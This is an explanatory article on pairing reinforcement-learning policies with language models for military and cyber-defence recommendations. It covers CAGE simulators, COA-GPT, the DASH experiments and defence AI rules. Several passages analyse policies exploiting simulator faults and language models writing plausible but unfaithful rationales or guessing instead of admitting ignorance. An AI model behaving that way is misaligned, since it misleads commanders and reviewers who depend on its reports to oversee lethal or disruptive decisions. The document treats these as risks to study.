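# Explaining and recommending defence decisions with reinforcement learning and language models

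## How reinforcement learning and language models can be joined for a defence decision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. A language model is trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Large language models (LLMs) can answer questions, summarise reports and write a fluent case for almost any decision.

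Defence researchers want to join reinforcement learning and language models because an agent can learn to choose well by playing through a simulated attack many thousands of times, but it outputs only a choice, without reasons. A language model can write the reasons that a commander or duty analyst would like to read, though it may have no access to why the agent chose as it did. Much of the open research concerns the defence of computer networks, for which free simulators exist. The same problem arises in wargaming, where Black and Darken (2024), at the US Naval Postgraduate School, want agents to help staffs find new courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff puts before its commander. They caution that an agent that wins the game is only a first step towards giving planners and commanders useful insight.

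### What a policy learns

CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition, is a concrete example. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) describe in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* how they ran defending programs against scripted attackers on a simulated factory network. The attacker starts with access to one user's machine and works towards the operational server, which the factory depends on.

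The *state* is the true and complete condition of the network at one moment, including which machines the attacker controls. The defender never sees the full state, only an *observation*, which consists of the alerts and other signals its sensors produce. These signals have gaps. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, reports that routine monitoring in this simulator misses about 5% of infections.

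An *action* is one thing the defender can do in one time step. There are 145 actions, most of which apply a verb to a machine, and three of those verbs matter here. Analyse inspects a machine. Remove gets rid of an intruder who has not yet gained root access (full administrative control), and fails otherwise. Restore rebuilds the machine from backup, which gets rid of an intruder with or without root access but carries a penalty. A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action.

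The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. Kiely and colleagues compute it as

R = −0.1 × (hosts held − 1) − (servers held) − (1 for a Restore) − 10 × (1 for an Impact)

The attacker "holds" a machine when it has root access there. The "− 1" excludes the starting foothold, which the defender cannot remove. An Impact is a successful disruption of the operational server. Every term is a penalty, so a perfect defence scores 0. Training aims to maximise the *discounted return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones multiplied by a factor γ for each step of delay.

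G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) set γ at 0.99 for the network defenders in *Ask the Expert*. In a simplified three-step example, the attacker has root access on the operational server and on nothing else beyond the foothold. If the defender restores the server immediately, it loses 1 point for the Restore and nothing afterwards, so G = −1. If it tries Remove first, the attempt fails and the attacker still holds the server (−1). The attacker strikes in the next step while holding the server (−11), and the defender then restores it (−1). The return is −1 + 0.99 × (−11) + 0.99² × (−1), or about −12.87. If the attacker did not have root access, Remove would work without losing any points, while Restore would still lose 1. On these simplified numbers, Restore has the higher expected return when the chance of root access exceeds 1 in 12.87, or roughly 8%.

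The usual training algorithm in this field is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates whether each action led to a better or worse return than expected, and makes the better actions more probable. It also clips the size of each update, which Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, value because it prevents drastic shifts in behaviour.

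The method works, at least in the simulator. Over 100 steps against the most direct attacker, one ensemble of PPO policies in the competition lost 11 to 12 points on average, while a rule-based baseline, Heuristic Restore, lost about 184, according to the organisers' figures in *Beyond CAGE* (2022).

None of this explains why the policy favours one action over another. A neural policy is a long chain of multiplications and sums, and training repeatedly adjusts its weights to raise the return, which has no term for an explanation. The policy takes in numbers (Vallabhaneni and colleagues compress the surroundings of a suspicious event into 64 of them) and outputs a probability for each action. PPO also trains a second network, but its output is just one more number, an estimate of the return still to come. A good score does not reveal the strategy either. The three leading agents in the competition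 had overlapping scores in the short games against the direct attacker, and Kiely and colleagues found that even algorithms of the same class had learned diverse strategies.

A policy may also choose an action because of a fault in its simulator, which no security manual would mention. According to *CybORG++* (2024), a corrected version of the simulator, several of the defender's actions in the original did not work as intended, and only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty. Any policy trained in the original has adapted to these faults.

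### An alert on the operational server

Suppose an alert appears on the operational server, and the defender's policy gives probabilities of 0.6 to Restore, 0.3 to Remove and 0.1 to Analyse. The actions come from CAGE Challenge 2, but the probabilities are invented. An operator could receive this result in several forms.

| Form | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | Restore the operational server. |
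| Recommendation with alternatives | Restore the operational server (0.6). Alternatives: Remove (0.3), Analyse (0.1). |
| Recommendation with a rationale | Restore the operational server. The alert suggests that an intruder has root access, which Remove cannot clear. A restore has a cost, but an attack on this server would cost far more. |

The alternatives come straight from the policy, but they are easy to misread. The 0.6 is the probability that the policy would pick Restore, not the probability that Restore is right. Some of the 0.3 on Remove may also be left over from training. PPO users commonly add a small bonus for spreading out the probabilities so that the agent keeps exploring, and both Martinez and colleagues and Vallabhaneni and colleagues do this. By the arithmetic above, a defender who thought root access was even 10% likely should always prefer Restore to Remove.

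The rationale's claims about Remove and about the costs fit the simulator's published rules, but a language model could have written the whole text from those rules, the alert and the word "Restore", without access to the policy. The operator would read the same text whether the policy responds to signs of root access or has learned that this scripted attacker tends to reach this server at around this time step, and so restores it on schedule.

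### What a language model knows and why it hallucinates

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over text. It generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. The same procedure also produces hallucinations, which are statements that the model's evidence does not support.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to both stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns the distribution of a huge body of text. They compare generating valid statements with the seemingly easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. They prove that, under conditions pretrained models roughly meet, the rate of generated errors is at least about twice the rate of sorting errors. Sorting errors are common when facts follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of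 the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

Later training could suppress the guesses, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

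*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations for hallucination. One is a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The other is that human raters, whose judgments steer later training, tend to prefer answers that agree with them. There is also some encouraging evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

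A language model's training text describes at most once what this server does on this network, and it does not contain the reason a particular policy gave Restore a probability of 0.6. Without evidence about the policy in its prompt, the model can offer only a reason that sounds likely.

Developers try to narrow the gap with domain knowledge. A *knowledge-based* language model draws on such knowledge, which may be stored in its weights. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025), by a Canadian military and academic team, compares four open models already trained on cybersecurity text. The team wrote 100 questions about networks of up to 13 machines and chose the best action for each by hand. They left the definitions of the actions out of the prompt to test the knowledge already in the weights. Such knowledge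 is always available, but it is only as recent as the end of training, and the reader has no document to check it against. It may also be subtly wrong for the case. For example, the general meaning of "remove" in security work may not include the rule that the Remove action fails against root access.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a library of doctrine for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the language model's prompt. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* that this supplies domain knowledge without further training. For the server, the library might hold an incident-response manual that tells staff to restore any operational server if they suspect root access. An operator can check the language model's rationale against that page. But the page states what the unit should do, and the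 reinforcement-learning policy has never had it as an input.

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as nodes and labelled links, which a program can query and turn into text for the language model. *Cyber Threat Mitigation with Knowledge-Infused Reinforcement Learning and LLM-Guided Policies* (Towhid, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) builds one while the agent trains. Its nodes are types of network traffic, mitigation actions and detection signatures. A link from a traffic type to an action stores the total reward for that pairing. A link from a signature to a traffic type stores a confidence score, which with the paper's usual starting values is (1 + correct detections) / (2 + all detections). A signature that was right in 8 of 10 detections therefore scores 9/12, or 0.75. The language model reads part of the graph and suggests an action.

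The graph is only partly a record of experience. The reward in the environment measures agreement with ranked lists of mitigations that three commercial language models produced, so much of what the graph stores is numerical data derived from those rankings.

*DEFENGRAPH* (2026) describes a system that combines retrieval with a graph. The system links alerts and incident tickets from cyber exercises, retrieves the chains of links most relevant to a new alert, and adds them to the prompt. Its recommendations came closer to what the human defenders had done, with recall of the actions on their tickets up by 20.3% and precision up by 19.4%. This is decent evidence of better advice, but it does not show whether a language model can explain a policy, because the language model writes the recommendations itself.

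### Where language enters

Language can enter during training, before the action or after the action, and what a text can explain depends on which.

Martinez and colleagues use the language model only during training. It reads a summary of recent moments at which an intrusion had just spread, and recommends Analyse, Remove or Restore for each affected machine. When the policy's action at such a moment matches the current advice for that machine, training adds up to 0.01 to the reward. After training, the defender runs as an ordinary policy, without the language model or any text. In the server example, a log of the advice could show that training had favoured Restore on this machine. That log would need careful reading, because a fixed fallback rule also favours Restore on machines that the language model's latest answer left out. The log also covers only the policy's training, so it would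 not identify which feature of today's alert led to the choice.

Text that comes before an action can be one of its causes. A language model might set a goal such as "keep the operational servers clean" and pass it to the policy as an input. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) warns that such designs typically turn suggestions into hard constraints, so that a mistake in the text carries over into the action. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), the language model takes over the defender's entire role in CAGE 4, a later challenge with several defenders on one network. Text written before the action is a better candidate for an explanation than a training log, but only if the action depends on it. A goal does not explain why the policy restored a server if the policy would have restored it under any goal.

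Vallabhaneni and colleagues use language models after a PPO policy has chosen one of five investigative steps. One model explains the step to the analyst in a narrative, another (the critic) checks that the system has cited enough evidence to justify it, and a person approves or rejects any change to the network. They assume that the language model will hallucinate and rely on these checks to limit the damage. The checks are sensible, but they test whether the step is justified, so a step can pass on evidence that played no part in the policy's choice.

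Cao and colleagues sort the field by which of four roles the language model plays, and *MIRA* (2026) still uses this scheme. Towhid and colleagues count five roles because they list hybrids separately. The roles do not correspond exactly to the points of entry.

| Role in the survey | What the language model does | Where language enters |
|---|---|---|
| Information processor | Extracts features from text or images, or translates them into a formal language | Before the action, in training and in use |
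| Reward designer | Scores the agent's behaviour, or writes the code that does | During training |
| Decision-maker | Generates actions or a shortlist of them | Before the action |
| Decision-maker | Supplies expert actions that pull the policy towards them | During training |
| Generator | Simulates the environment for the agent to practise in | During training |
| Generator | Interprets the policy for a human reader | After the action |

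The two methods in the decision-maker's row differ in what an operator can inspect to explain a decision. An operator can inspect a shortlist that contains only Restore and Remove, and it explains why Analyse was not chosen. Expert actions that shaped the weights months earlier leave nothing to inspect at the moment of decision. Cao and colleagues found little work on the policy interpreter in 2024, and they held that its quality depends on how well the language model understands the policy's inputs and implicit logic. In the server example, the interpreter's inputs might be only the alert and three probabilities.

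The same sentence about root access could be a cause of the decision to restore the server or a guess about it made afterwards. The sentence's *plausibility* is how convincing it is to a reader, whether or not it is true of the policy. Its *faithfulness* is the degree to which it states what determined the policy's choice.

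## What military recommendation systems offer and what the rules require

A recommendation is a proposal for action made to someone with the authority to reject it. In the server example, "an intruder probably has root access" is a prediction, which is true or false whatever anyone does about it. "Restore the server" is a recommendation when a duty analyst reads it. If the analyst's superior then tells a technician to do it, that is an order. The technician has a duty to carry it out, and the superior is accountable for it. If the software starts the restore without waiting for anyone, that is an autonomous action.

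The policy performs the same calculation whether the software displays "Restore" or carries out that action. The output counts as a recommendation only because a person must decide before anything happens and has the time and grounds to refuse. US targeting doctrine may be moving away from this arrangement. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of the doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not release. According to the revised text, a human currently initiates each action, but AI may in future initiate actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

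To refuse sensibly, a commander needs several things besides the proposal itself.

| What the commander needs | For the operational server | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Remove or Analyse | The policy's other probabilities |
| Expected outcomes | At a 10% chance of root access, Restore loses 1 point and Remove loses about 1.3 on average | Simulator runs, or arithmetic on the published rules |
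| Assumptions | The backup is clean, and this attacker behaves like the ones in training | The people who built the simulator and trained the policy |
| Uncertainty | How likely root access is, given this alert | A separate estimate, because the policy's 0.6 is not one |
| Record | The alert, the version of the policy, the text on the screen, and who approved what and when | Logging software |

A language model can turn all of this into readable prose, provided that its prompt contains the outcomes and the uncertainty.

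### COA-GPT

COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory, has an unusually detailed public description for a military planning tool. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used two versions of GPT-4, one for text alone and one that also accepts images, without further training. Their long prompt assigns the model the role of a commander's assistant and includes excerpts from military doctrine. The excerpts are very short. They list six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks, with a sentence or so of comment. Most of the military knowledge in COA-GPT must therefore already be in GPT-4's weights.

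The staff enters the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of all units with their positions. The model returns one or more courses of action, each with a name, an overview of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. The commander picks one and asks for changes in ordinary language. Once the commander approves a final version, the software runs it in a simulator and reports how it performed.

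The prompt tells the model to use the overview to explain why the plan is feasible, why it is acceptable (the advantage justifies the cost and risk), why it suits the mission and how it differs from the other plans. These are sensible tests, but the model has to explain why its plan passes them rather than report whether it does, and it writes the explanation before anyone has simulated the plan. The overview comes before the commands in the output template, so it could still influence them. Goecks and Waytowich scored only what the commands achieved in the simulator, so their results do not show whether the overview had any influence.

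The simulator was a custom map for the strategy game StarCraft II. On this map, a force has to cross a river and take an objective on the far side. The score rises by 10 for each unit that advances over a bridge and each enemy unit lost. It falls by 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge.

In this study, only competitors use reinforcement learning. One was trained with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), an older algorithm related to PPO. Another used the same algorithm with a curriculum, a planned sequence of practice tasks, derived from a single human demonstration. Each agent had two versions, one that took images as input and one that took lists of unit positions. Goecks and Waytowich took the scores for all four from an earlier publication rather than rerunning the agents.

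Without human help, the text-only version of COA-GPT outscored all four on average. The version with images roughly matched them, and outscored them after receiving feedback. The best version's mean score was 3.4% below that of a human expert who played 15 games. The curriculum agent needed 112,000 simulated battles to train, while COA-GPT produced a plan within seconds.

The COA-GPT experiment is decent evidence that GPT-4 can draft a workable opening plan quickly, but much weaker evidence that it plans better than a trained reinforcement-learning policy. Each version of COA-GPT played 50 games, but with only five different plans. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the variation in scores to differences between the plans, since the game is mostly deterministic, so the sample is closer to five than to 50. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suspect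 this is because it gave each unit one command at the start, whereas the reinforcement-learning agents and the human expert kept issuing commands throughout. The enemy mostly held fixed positions, which suits a planner that cannot react. The "human feedback" consisted of the same two scripted instructions for every plan, and the second specified how to divide up the force, so some of the improvement came from whoever wrote that instruction.

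The Army later included COA-GPT in its largest experimental exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. An Army release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes COA-GPT as an experimental platform with interchangeable components. Leaders at several levels can now convey their intent by drawing on a shared map as well as in words. The programme manager, Amar Marathe, calls clear communication of intent to machines a major scientific hurdle. The Army claims planning could shrink from days or hours to seconds, but its release gives no performance figures, so the 2024 game remains the better evidence of how good the plans are.

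### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more striking numbers from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In this series of experiments, software teams build planning tools and test them with serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, dealt with one narrow function, matching available weapon systems to a given target. The Department of Defense's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with humans. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more guarded in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the tools generated ten plans in about eight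 seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but not all of the tools' plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also had flaws. In one case, the department put the validity of a tool's recommendations at 70% and said that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised it above 90%.

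The best-known figures come from DASH 3, in September 2025, where teams from the US, Canada and the UK worked on broader problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, said the tools were up to 90% faster than traditional methods, although a 90% cut from 19 minutes would leave nearly two minutes rather than under one.

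The 97% is one tool's score, while the 48% is for the human planners as a group. Henley does not give the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the percentages. Ohlund qualified these results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The winning company, which the Air Force has not named, had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the narrative documents into a form its software could use. The organisers had deliberately taken the human planners outside their normal training, given them about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and put them under time pressure. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience.

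A commentary in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, adds that the exercise was a two-week sprint and far from deployment. Simulation limits also meant that weather was not fully part of the test, so people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A few months earlier, Claude had found the tools making mistakes about weather. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, which is encouraging, though perhaps less surprising given that the tools had a clean and complete briefing to work from.

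According to Ohlund, none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for reaching an executable plan. One participant called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and said they increased her trust in the system.

A later DASH experiment tested competing tools through a common, government-owned interface. A photograph's code in Henley's U.S. Air Force article, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, suggests a date of July 2026. The article reports a focus on game theory and on problems without a perfect answer, but gives no viability figures. Such problems would be a harder test, because a plan's merits would depend on trade-offs that reviewers cannot simply mark as valid or invalid.

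Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, cites Besner Carranza, a senior airman from DASH 2, who said that in most cases the AI gave reasons for its ranking of the options. The Air Force has not published anything on how the tools produced these reasons or whether they matched the calculation behind the ranking.

### Which of these systems use reinforcement learning

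As far as the public record shows, none of these systems chooses its recommendations with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. COA-GPT in 2024 was a language model with a prompt, and the Army's 2026 release mentions only generative and agentic AI, meaning language models that can carry out tasks in several steps. GPT-4's developer used reinforcement learning to make its answers more helpful, but this general training on human preferences is quite different from learning to win a simulated battle.

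The DASH tools are harder to classify. The official accounts mention language models and "algorithms" but do not describe any particular tool's method. The rate of more than 6,000 solutions an hour, or nearly two per second, looks more like an optimiser (a program that searches combinations for the best score) than a language model writing out plans, though this is only an inference from the speed. A company could also have used reinforcement learning without anyone announcing it.

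The same uncertainty applies to systems already in use. According to War on the Rocks, Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System identifies potential targets and passes them into a workflow for military leaders. Lyngaas also reports that language models such as Anthropic's Claude have helped sift data in the Iran war. Neither account describes a reinforcement-learning policy. Systems that combine reinforcement learning with language models, such as the wargame ReLeGSim, are research systems.

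What an explanation has to cover depends on the kind of system that made the recommendation. If a language model wrote both the plan and the reasons, the question is whether those reasons match the model's own computation. An optimiser has an explicit score, so a developer can at least print the terms that put one option above another. A neural policy produces no text and has no readable score, so the Air Force's and Army's results provide little evidence about whether a language model can explain one faithfully.

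### What the rules require

"Traceable" is one of five ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. It calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The principle does not require a true account of why a system recommended a particular action, so a programme can satisfy it with good records of the system and good training for its users.

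The stricter US text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department summarises its central requirement as a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires evidence that weapon systems perform reliably under realistic conditions, and it requires their AI to be consistent with the ethical principles. The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. The directive also says that relevant personnel should be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources in a weapon. This, too, is a requirement on the system. An operator could explain how the network works in general and what data went into it without knowing why it ranked one option first.

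The directive also might not cover planning aids. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and a program that drafts courses of action for a staff is not obviously a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, would close this gap by treating the software-driven sequence from finding a target to striking it, known as the kill chain, as a weapon system in its own right.

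NATO is more explicit. The six principles for responsible use of AI that allies agreed in 2021 include "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures, with checks at NATO or national level. The wording refers to applications rather than individual decisions. It could support a demand to explain a single decision, but a member state could also read it as requiring documentation and testing.

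The United Kingdom's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, implements principles that the ministry published in 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires relevant people to appropriately understand both AI systems and their outputs. Because it covers outputs, this principle is closer than the American or NATO wording to a requirement about individual recommendations. But a plausible explanation can make readers feel that they understand an output, and the principle includes no method for checking that the explanation is faithful.

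All of these formulas use "appropriate" or "appropriately", leaving each programme to decide how much understanding is enough, and for whom. That is reasonable for rules covering everything from logistics software to missiles, but it also means a developer could present a fluent rationale as evidence of compliance without testing it against the learned policy. Even the wording on human judgment differs among allies. Australia's coalition partners have three different policy formulations, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site.

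On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the US defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS. In late July, when Tan (2026) wrote *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the update was still pending and people disagreed over what "autonomous weapons" meant. The deadline was 3 September. On 16 September a press article by Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, still cited the 2023 text, so it is unclear whether the department has issued a new one.

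Congress may also write the directive's human-judgment requirement into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would do so. This would make the requirement harder for a future administration to drop, but requiring human judgment does not ensure faithful explanations. The unpublished targeting doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but Bloomberg found that it does not supply them.

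A new Pentagon instruction on software shows how officials tend to understand traceability in practice. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, from 8 September 2026, software teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The instruction covers AI that helps write code, not AI that advises commanders. A similar record for a decision aid would be useful because it would let an investigator find out which model was running, although it would not contain the reason for any recommendation.

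### Checking a decision afterwards

Suppose the operator accepts the recommendation, the restore stops the factory for a shift, and there turns out to have been no intruder. The rationale on file is that the alert suggested root access. A reviewer who checks the original alert may find no sign of root access in it. That shows the rationale was wrong, but not what went wrong in the policy. The policy may have misread the alert, in which case the developers should look at how it handles alerts. Or it may restore this server on schedule, and the language model generated a plausible but false reason. The developers should then look at the scripted attacker the policy trained against, and the unit should stop trusting the explainer.

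To tell these cases apart, the reviewer has to rerun the same policy on the same observation, then change the alert and see whether the choice changes. This requires the saved weights and observation, but a programme could meet every rule above without keeping the observation. The test is harder for a planner like COA-GPT, because a second run may not reproduce the plan under investigation. Goecks and Waytowich got plans from the same mission data that differed enough to account for most of the variation in the plans' scores. The reviewer would need the original output and, ideally, a fixed copy of the model with the settings it ran under.

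A reviewer can at least challenge a rationale that gets the facts wrong. But if the alert really had shown signs of root access, and the policy had restored the server only because a restore was scheduled, checking the same text against the evidence would not reveal the problem. The reviewer would close the case, and the policy would restore the server on schedule again even if there were no intruder.

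These problems came up in Congress at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held in Washington on 16 September 2026. According to Oliverio's account, witnesses warned that human approval may not amount to control over decisions that involve AI, that targeting may move too fast for the people who are supposed to check it, and that recommendations are hard to reconstruct afterwards. The listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, and none came from the Pentagon. The hearing therefore shows what critics fear, but it does not measure how often officers approve things they have not checked.

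The DASH figures suggest that the fear about speed is reasonable. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of one vendor's 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours to read an hour's output. In practice the officer will look at the top few, so the software's ranking largely determines the choice, and the reasons for the ranking matter more than the reasons for any one plan. War on the Rocks argues that as models improve, coherent prose can hide a weak assumption, and that reviewing a polished plan at speed is a different task from building one.

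Lyngaas reports that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Some Democrats in Congress have pressed the Pentagon on whether AI was partly at fault for a US strike that hit an Iranian school in February 2026. In the opinion piece *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) notes that the school strike has been blamed mainly on human error. She adds that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

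## Language-model advice during the training of a policy

*Advice* is language-model output that influences a policy's training or its actions. It can be a score, a probability for each action or the name of one action, and it doesn't have to include a reason. The designs in this section use a language model mainly to change what the policy learns, although it can also set goals for a policy at run time.

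An adviser can act as a reward designer or a decision-maker, two of the roles in the first section's table. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used a language model as a reward designer in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*. They described a simulator to the model, had it design rewards for several attacker and defender personas, and trained an ensemble of network defenders on those rewards.

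*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) compares four more ways to use a teacher's recommended action in training, tested in CAGE Challenge 2. *Reward shaping* adds points when the agent follows the recommendation. *Action masking* lowers the probability of every other action while the agent gathers experience. An *auxiliary loss* adds a term that raises the loss (the number that PPO's updates are meant to reduce) when the agent disagrees with the teacher. The fourth method appends the recommendation to the observation, and the agent must learn how to use it.

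The teacher in this comparison was a briefly trained reinforcement-learning agent, not a language model. With the auxiliary loss, the learner matched its teacher's score by about episode 20, while plain PPO needed about 110 episodes. Masking gave good scores from the start, but they dipped when the guidance ended. Reward shaping and the extra input made no noticeable difference.

### A knowledge graph and a penalty for disagreement

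Towhid and colleagues, from Canada's National Research Council, the University of Regina and Defence Research and Development Canada, combine an extra input with a loss term. Their agent works on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic in which each record, or flow, summarises an exchange between two machines. The agent makes one decision per episode, about a single flow, so its choice never affects what happens next.

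A decision tree first classifies the flow as benign or as one of seven kinds of attack. Each of the tree's 1,451 paths serves as a detection signature. The agent observes the predicted type, the signature's identity and its track record, but not the true type. It picks one of 14 countermeasures from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, or takes no action.

The knowledge graph records past rewards, signature confidence and which traffic types the detector confuses. In one example, 15% of the flows that signature 3776 labels benign are part of a denial-of-service attack. The advice reaches the agent in five steps.

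1. Software looks up the predicted type and the signature in the graph and turns the connected links into text.
2. It drops actions that have earned negative rewards, unless they are linked to a type the detector may have missed.
3. Phi-3.5 mini, a small Microsoft language model, reads the text and names one action. Its prompt tells it to choose an action with a recorded reward of 5.00 if there is one, and otherwise to use its knowledge of ATT&CK.
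4. The software appends this action and its past reward to the agent's observation.
5. During training, the loss includes a penalty when the agent's policy differs from the language model's.

The loss is

L_total = L_RL + λ × D(π ‖ π_LM)

where L_RL is PPO's ordinary loss, π is the agent's policy, π_LM is the language model's policy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

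D(π ‖ π_LM) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / π_LM(a)]

The sum runs over all actions. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the agent gives more probability to actions that have low probability under the language model.

In the running example, the policy gives Restore 0.6, Remove 0.3 and Analyse 0.1. Suppose the language model's advice is Restore 0.2, Remove 0.7 and Analyse 0.1.

| Action | Calculation | Contribution |
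|---|---|---|
| Restore | 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) | 0.659 |
| Remove | 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.7) | −0.254 |
| Analyse | 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.1) | 0 |
| Total | | 0.405 |

The penalty adds 0.405 to the loss with λ = 1 and about 0.04 with λ = 0.1. Training can reduce it by moving probability from Restore to Remove. For example, the divergence falls to 0.109 when the policy gives Restore a probability of 0.4, Remove 0.5 and the remaining action 0.1. The formula doesn't account for why the language model prefers Remove, so a misreading of the alert produces the same penalty as a sound reason if it leads to the same probabilities.

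The formula requires a probability for every action, but Phi-3.5 outputs only one action. If all the others had probability zero, the penalty would be infinite for any agent that ever chose one of them. An implementation therefore has to give the other actions some probability, but Towhid and colleagues do not describe how they did this.

They tried two fixed values of the penalty weight λ. Training settled faster with λ = 1, but at a slightly lower reward than plain PPO. With λ = 0.1 it reached the same reward as plain PPO, though it took a little longer to settle. They therefore *annealed* the penalty, starting with a high λ and lowering it steadily during training.

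Plain PPO had an average test reward of 1.13 out of a possible 5, and the agent with advice reached 2.88. A third agent, whose network was pre-trained to copy the language model's choices, reached 4.91. The results are less favourable when broken down by type of traffic.

| Traffic | Share of test flows | Plain PPO | With advice | With advice and pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 80.3% | −5.0 | −0.11 | 4.99 |
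| Port scans and denial of service | 19.0% | 5.0 | 4.98 to 5.0 | 4.99 to 5.0 |
| Password guessing (SSH, FTP) | 0.5% | 1.99 | −3.87, −4.99 | 1.97, 1.98 |
| Web attacks | 0.1% | −5.0 | −4.88 | −4.94 |
| Infiltration | 0.1% | 5.0 | 2.20 | 2.35 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from benign traffic. Among attacks, the pre-trained agent beats plain PPO only on web attacks, by 0.06 points, and both agents nearly always fail there. Plain PPO scored −5 on benign flows because it intervened in every one. A rule to do nothing whenever the detector reported benign traffic would have fixed this, since the detector recognises 99.88% of benign flows. The averages are hard to reconcile with the class scores. Weighting the class scores by the number of flows gives about −3.1, 0.8 and 5.0, rather than the reported 1.13, 2.88 and 4.91.

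Pre-training clearly mattered, but Towhid and colleagues did not test it without the graph and the penalty. Phi-3.5 with the graph but no reinforcement learning chose correctly more than 98% of the time when the detector was right. The final agent may only have learned to copy Phi-3.5's choices.

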